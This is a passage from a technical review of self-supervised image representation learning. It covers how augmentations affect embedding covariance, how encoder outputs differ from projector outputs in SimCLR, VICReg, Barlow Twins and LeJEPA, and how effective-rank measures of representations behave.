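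The approximation fails when the slope changes noticeably within the range of the alteration. For example, the function tanh(x) levels off towards −1 and 1. At x = 3 with noise of variance 1, the formula gives an output variance of about 0.0001, but the true value is about 0.007 because some of the views land where the function is steep. Crops and greyscale conversion are large alterations, so the formula is at best a rough guide for them.

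An appendix to Chung and Kim's paper also gives JAJᵀ as the cross-covariance between two views in Barlow Twins. That can't be right for independent alterations, which add nothing to the covariance between views. Writing Cov f(x) for the covariance of the unaltered inputs' embeddings, we get

covariance between two views ≈ Cov f(x),

covariance of a single view ≈ Cov f(x) + E[JAJᵀ].

These correspond to WBWᵀ and WTWᵀ in the linear theory. Augmentation therefore enters Barlow Twins only through the standard deviations used to standardise the outputs. VICReg's covariance term includes the covariance from augmentation, but only summed with the covariance between inputs. Chung and Kim's explanation requires the rows of J to be independent, but neither loss directly forces this, because two outputs can be uncorrelated overall even if they respond to alterations in correlated ways.

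Their measurements don't depend on that explanation. They computed how evenly the Jacobian's singular values are spread for 26 trained image encoders, and tested whether each encoder could match pictures by which shape was on the left and which on the right when all the colours had changed. This evenness correlated with accuracy at 0.69, while a common measure of how evenly the embeddings' variance is distributed correlated at only 0.11. Barlow Twins and VICReg did best, at about 44%, compared with 25% for guessing.

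It is less clear that their losses were the reason. The three most accurate encoders were also the only three that used a ResNet-50. The third, SwAV, assigns pictures to clusters and has no decorrelation term, yet its singular values were the most evenly spread of all 26 encoders. Untrained networks differed little in how evenly their singular values were spread, so the differences arise during training, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the architecture.

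## What trained encoders retain before and after the projector

The covariance formulas describe the embedding, but later tasks usually rely on the encoder output, which can contain much more information. For example, training with colour jitter may leave almost no colour information in the embedding but plenty in the encoder output.

### How a feature survives below the projector

A two-layer linear model is enough to produce this difference. Suppose the encoder multiplies colour by w and a linear projector multiplies it by p, so colour has weight pw in the embedding. Squared VICReg with c = 2 drives the embedding variance of colour to zero, but because the loss depends only on pw, either w or p can become zero.

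The starting weights determine whether the encoder or the projector removes colour. As in the two-layer network described earlier, w² − p² stays constant during training, where w is the encoder's colour weight and p is the projector's. If w starts at 1 and p at 0.5, p falls to 0 and w falls only to √0.75, or about 0.87. The embedding then contains no colour, but the encoder output keeps three quarters of its original colour variance. If the starting values are swapped, w falls to 0 instead, and the encoder output loses colour too.

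Weight decay changes the outcome by gradually shrinking w to zero too, because once p is zero, nothing in the loss counteracts the decay. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) proves more generally that if training shrinks every direction that does not contribute to the loss, an encoder trained with a linear projector of rank k ends up with an output of rank at most k.

A deep encoder probably keeps colour for other reasons too. For example, its early layers may use colour to find the edge between a red petal and a green leaf, and some of that colour information can reach the output.

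### Predicting the augmentation from each vector

In a classic test, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), the paper that introduced SimCLR, added rotation, Gaussian noise and Sobel filtering (which reduces a picture to its edges) to the usual augmentations during training. It then trained small networks to predict which transformation a view had undergone, using either the vector before the projector or the vector after it. Both vectors had 2,048 entries, so their size can't explain the difference in accuracy.

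| Question about the view | Chance | Encoder output | Projector output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale? | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations? | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy? | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or Sobel-filtered? | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Rotation can be read quite well from the encoder output but not from the embedding. Noise and filtering nearly follow the same pattern. Greyscale remains readable in the embedding, even though the matching term also penalises any difference between a grey view and a coloured one. This is probably because a feature with very small variance adds little to the matching term, and a classifier with unrestricted weights can amplify it. An embedding is therefore not necessarily completely invariant to every augmentation used in training.

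Chaudhry repeated the comparison in 2026 with a ResNet-18 trained by SimCLR on CIFAR-10. A linear probe reached 52.27% on the encoder output and 37.55% on the projector output. A probe with a hidden layer scored 3.19 points higher on the encoder output and 6.01 points higher on the projector output. The projector output therefore retained some information that the linear probe could not extract.

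Chaudhry rotated pictures gradually and measured how far their encodings spread out. The projector reduced the mean squared spread from 0.0225 to 0.0010, a 21.85-fold drop that is the study's headline figure. But distances between classes also shrank by a factor of 3.89, or about 15 when squared. Relative to the squared distances between classes, the spread fell only about 1.4-fold. The network was also weak, trained for just 50 epochs, and the measurement covered 15 pictures.

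### Training with and without a projector

The projector also changes what the encoder learns. Jing and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs with several kinds of projector and tested the encoder output with a linear probe.

| Projector | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-layer nonlinear | 66.5% |
| Fixed, low-rank and diagonal (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Fixed, low-rank | 62.3% |
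| Trainable linear | 61.1% |
| Trainable diagonal | 60.2% |
| Orthogonal | 52.2% |
| None | 51.5% |

They also found that many singular values of the 2,048-dimensional encoder outputs collapsed without a projector, but not with a linear or nonlinear one.

The results for linear projectors fit the two-layer theory well. Adjacent layers align during training, so a rotation inside the projector adds nothing, and a diagonal matrix does almost as well as a full one. An orthogonal projector performs about as badly as no projector. It can rotate the encoder output but can't shrink any part of it, so all the shrinking happens in the encoder.

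The best linear projectors in the table are fixed, so a projector can be useful without being trained. It helps just by leaving part of the encoder output outside the loss. DirectCLR does this simply, by computing InfoNCE on only the first d₀ entries of the encoder output.

The ignored entries still contain useful features because of the ResNet's residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The gradient from the first d₀ entries passes back through the last block and trains all the channels of the layer before it. The residual connection then copies those channels into the full output. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that DirectCLR therefore still relies on a nonlinear projector, the encoder's last block, and that their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse. The 3.8-point gap between DirectCLR and the nonlinear projector also remains unexplained.

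*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* supports the idea that the end of an encoder acts as a makeshift projector when there isn't a separate one. In ResNets trained by SimCLR without a projector, the encoder's last stage lost rank, but the spectrum of the stage before it was almost the same as with a projector. With a projector, the low values in the spectrum appeared in the projector's last layer. Rank therefore seems to fall mainly in whichever layer feeds the loss. Regularising only that layer's weights raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet-100 by more than one point.

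The same paper found that Barlow Twins without a projector collapsed further than SimCLR, although its loss explicitly penalises correlated outputs. This fits the earlier calculation, in which Barlow Twins' small penalty on overlap favoured duplicate outputs.

### Absorbing the augmented directions

*Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) explains the projector through its kernel, the set of directions that it maps to zero. Suppose the encoder outputs for two views are h and h + d, where d is the change caused by augmentation. A linear projector P maps them to Ph and Ph + Pd, which are equal if Pd = 0, meaning that d lies in the kernel. The more independent directions these changes span, the larger the kernel has to be and the lower the rank of P.

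The projector more likely gives small weights to directions with a low view correlation r and larger weights to the rest. If its kernel had to contain every direction that augmentation disturbs, the embedding in the four-direction example would collapse completely, because augmentation disturbs all four. The repulsion between unrelated inputs prevents this collapse.

The paper's experiments are consistent with this milder version. A ResNet-18 with 512 outputs and a linear projector with 128 were trained on CIFAR-100 with small, moderate or large augmentations. Crops kept at least 90% of the picture under small augmentations and could keep as little as 8% under large ones. Stronger augmentation lowered the rank of the projector's weights, but the encoder output had close to full rank in all three cases. Classification accuracy from the encoder output was highest with large augmentations.

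The kernel also suggests a plausible reason why nonlinear projectors work better than linear ones. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, with a different matrix in each region. Suppose colour jitter moves the encoder output for a flower in one direction and the output for a car in another. A linear projector has to suppress both directions for every picture, along with anything else that varies along them. A nonlinear projector can suppress the first direction near flowers and the second near cars, which gives the encoder more freedom in how it arranges its features. The experiments used linear projectors, so they don't test this explanation.

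### Stretching and shrinking the signal

The absorption account doesn't explain why a linear projector that removes nothing would change the accuracy of a linear probe. Gui, Ma and Zhong (2023), in *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning*, studied this by freezing a trained ResNet-18 and training only a 512 × 512 linear projector, using SimCLR's loss and images from STL-10. They then examined how the projector affected the difference between the average encodings of two classes.

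Most of this difference lay along the directions that the projector stretched most or shrank most. Higher temperatures strengthened the stretching and raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the embeddings. In simulations with two Gaussian classes, strong augmentation and a high temperature stretched the direction that separates the classes, while weak augmentation and a low temperature shrank it.

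The formulas for the linear encoder reproduce the effect of augmentation. Let the direction between the classes have variance 5 in the encoder output, let another direction have variance 1, and let augmentation add noise of variance a to both. Under the spectral contrastive loss, a direction's variance in the embedding is r, so its squared weight is

r/t = b/(a + b)².

With a = 0.1, the squared weights are 0.19 for the class direction and 0.83 for the other. All the view correlations are then near 1, so the loss nearly equalises the variances by shrinking the largest. With a = 5, the squared weights are 0.050 and 0.028, so the class direction has the larger weight. The two weights are equal at a = √5, or about 2.2. This calculation omits SimCLR's normalisation, so it does not cover the effect of temperature.

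Such rescaling affects a probe trained by gradient descent, which converges on separable classes to the classifier with the widest margin, because that margin depends on the scale of each direction. For a Gaussian mixture, Gui and colleagues show that stretching the signal raises the probe's accuracy and shrinking it lowers the accuracy.

Their analysis assumes the encoder is already good, so it can explain why a classifier does worse on the embedding than on the encoder output, but not why Jing and colleagues got a better encoder by training with a projector.

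### Newer evidence on the projector

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, derive guarantees for the encoder output and conclude that a good projector should filter out information unnecessary for the contrastive objective. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) cites work that attributes the embedding's poor performance to its specialisation in augmentation invariance, which later tasks seldom require.

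The projector doesn't always lower the rank, however. Chaudhry examined published models trained with DINO, VICReg and Barlow Twins. DINO's projector compressed the encodings into fewer dimensions. VICReg's covariance penalty requires a full-rank embedding, and its projector expanded the encodings.

LeJEPA, which pushes the embedding towards an isotropic Gaussian, shows the same reversal. According to *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), the 64-dimensional projector output of a trained LeJEPA model was nearly isotropic. The encoder output was about fifty times further from a Gaussian, so the projector had produced the required shape without the encoder output having to match it. The encoder output also had fewer effective dimensions than those of DINO and a related method, iBOT.

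*Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) suggests that a change in the loss affects the projector output more than the encoder output. Its loss compares the projector output with a target distribution along random directions. Adding the eigenvectors of the feature covariance to those directions substantially raised probe accuracy on the projector output. After 100 epochs on ImageNet, the same change moved accuracy on the encoder output only from slightly below VICReg's to slightly above it.

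A nonlinear projector may also help training escape complete collapse. Chaudhry started SimSiam close to collapse, without batch normalisation (a layer that standardises activations across the batch). When the projector used smooth activation functions, the loss developed a direction of negative curvature just as the variance of the encodings began to recover. With ReLUs, no such direction appeared, and the network stayed near collapse unless it had batch normalisation or a larger learning rate. Since many successful methods use ReLUs, this escape from collapse can't be the main reason projectors work.

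### Tasks that need the removed feature

If training removes colour from the embedding but not from the encoder output, accuracy on tasks that depend on colour may fall less than the theory of the embedding predicts. Earlier work by Zini et al. and Lee et al. showed that colour augmentation can lower accuracy on flower classification. Results on larger models are mixed.

The SimCLR paper varied the strength of colour distortion while keeping everything else fixed. Increasing it from one eighth of the default to the full default raised SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. This fits the linear theory, in which labels can make up for weak augmentation. SimCLR has no labels, and with cropping alone, colour has a high r because two crops of one picture usually have similar colours. The encoder can then easily match the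 crops by colour.

A large SimCLR encoder trained with full colour distortion nevertheless reached 95.0% on flowers, compared with 94.2% for a supervised encoder. It trailed the supervised encoder by 8.0 points on bird species and 8.8 points on car models. Colour presumably matters for identifying birds but hardly at all for telling car models apart, so a loss of colour would not explain both gaps. They may come from differences in how well the encoders capture fine detail, or from the labels used in supervised training.

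More recent comparisons have similar problems. In the LeJEPA paper, Balestriero and LeCun report accuracy on the same flower dataset with ten labelled pictures per class. LeJEPA reached 92.5%, compared with 88.2% for I-JEPA, a JEPA for images. But I-JEPA trained on a larger version of ImageNet reached 98.9%. With a single labelled picture per class, the larger training set roughly doubled I-JEPA's accuracy, from 44.7% to 89.7%. Differences in training data can hide the effect of an augmentation, so accuracy on flowers is good evidence of that effect only when nothing else changes. Predicting the augmentation directly, as in the SimCLR test, shows more clearly whether a representation retains information about it.

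### Keeping the information on purpose

Several methods from before 2025 try to keep features that augmentation would remove. Xiao and colleagues give one encoder several embedding spaces. Positive pairs differ in all augmentations in the first space and share one augmentation, such as the same rotation or colour shift, in each of the others. In the example, views that share the colour shift have the whole colour variance of 24 in common, so r for colour rises from 0.25 to 1 in that space. Because all the spaces use the same encoder, it has to keep colour.

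Lee and colleagues instead add a small network that takes the encoder outputs for both views and predicts how their augmentations differed, for example in crop position or colour shift. For a linear encoder, the difference between the outputs is W(e − e′), which contains information about the colour shift only if W puts nonzero weight on colour. The usual loss still acts on the embedding, so the projector can still remove colour from it.

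CoCor, from *Contrastive Learning with Consistent Representations* (2023), learns how similar a view should be to the original based on the augmentations applied, instead of requiring all views to match. A heavily altered image may therefore lie further from the original than a lightly altered one. Similarity is a single number, though, so it doesn't by itself ensure that a later classifier can tell a colour shift from a blur.

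All three methods change what a positive pair requires, which in the linear theory matters more than the exact form of the loss. *Augmentations vs Algorithms* (Morningstar et al., 2024) is consistent with this. It put several popular methods into a common framework and found that new losses or prediction networks often changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, while better augmentations added two to four. These benchmark scores don't measure which features the encoders kept, but they suggest that better losses were not the main source of progress.

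### What effective rank measures

Without labels, researchers often judge an encoder by its spectrum. Since few eigenvalues are exactly zero in practice, there are several softer measures than a count of the nonzero ones:

- The number of eigenvalues above a threshold, or the number of principal components needed to reach, say, 95% of the variance.
- The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. It equals the number of dimensions when all the eigenvalues are the same and 1 when only one is above zero.
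- RankMe, which divides each singular value of the table of outputs by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and computes exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).
- The decay exponent α, found by fitting λᵢ ∝ i^(−α) to the eigenvalues in descending order. A small α means a flat spectrum.

These measures depend on which features an encoder keeps and on how it scales them. The table applies three of them to four-output encoders that all keep the example's four directions.

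| Encoder | Components for 95% of variance | Participation ratio | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the data | 3 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Spectral contrastive | 4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Fixed identity covariance | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Each encoder is an invertible rescaling of the others, so all three contain the same information. The last one has the highest rank on every measure that distinguishes it from the others, although three quarters of the variance in its colour output is augmentation noise.

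Like a plain count, these softer measures do not show which features fill the dimensions. If weaker jitter raised r for colour to 0.75, an encoder with three outputs and a fixed identity covariance would keep colour instead of fine detail, but all three measures would still be exactly 3.

Rank is more informative when little else changes. RankMe compares runs of one method with different settings, always on the same vector. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* warns against using rank to compare encoder output with embedding, because the two have different sizes and purposes. For example, LeJEPA's embedding has a participation ratio of 0.91 of the maximum, closer to isotropic than the embeddings that Das and Chaudhari examined, while its encoder output is much less isotropic. Choosing between them by isotropy alone would mean keeping the embedding and wrongly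 discarding the encoder output.

LeJEPA's best published model, a large vision transformer, reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe. More embedding dimensions didn't help LeJEPA's encoder either. In tests with a smaller transformer, Balestriero and LeCun increased the embedding from 64 to 1,024 dimensions, which lowered the accuracy of the encoder output by 0.8 to 1.6 points in all four settings.

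They propose using the training loss itself to measure quality. Across many settings, its rank correlation with probe accuracy was about 85%, and nearly 99% after a correction for the loss weight λ. The loss is useful for tuning a model when the augmentations are fixed, but not for choosing between augmentations. In the example, with four outputs and a fixed covariance, weakening the colour jitter from 18 to 2 lowers the distance between views from 2.9 to 1.9. The loss improves because the task is easier, whether or not colour is useful.

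One model does better with a lower-rank embedding. In *Weight-Space Physics*, Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of VICReg to pair settings of two constants in a simplified quantum field theory with the 19,689 weights of a neural network that simulates the theory at each setting. Because only the two constants vary across the dataset, they removed VICReg's covariance term, which would have pushed the embedding to use all 16 of its dimensions.

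Without the covariance term, two principal components held 98.5% of the variance; with it, about 13 were needed to reach 95%. A decoder turned the embeddings back into network weights for settings not used in training. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the resulting simulations scored 0.88 without the term and 0.61 with it.

The extra components held little new information. The dimension of the embeddings, estimated from distances between neighbouring points, was 2.01 without the covariance term and 2.36 with it. The term seems to have bent a two-dimensional sheet through many more dimensions, much as nonlinear functions of background can fill several outputs of an encoder. Göbel and colleagues could recognise this because they knew the correct dimension in advance. The correct dimension is unknown for photographs, where a low rank could equally mean that the encoder has lost fine detail.
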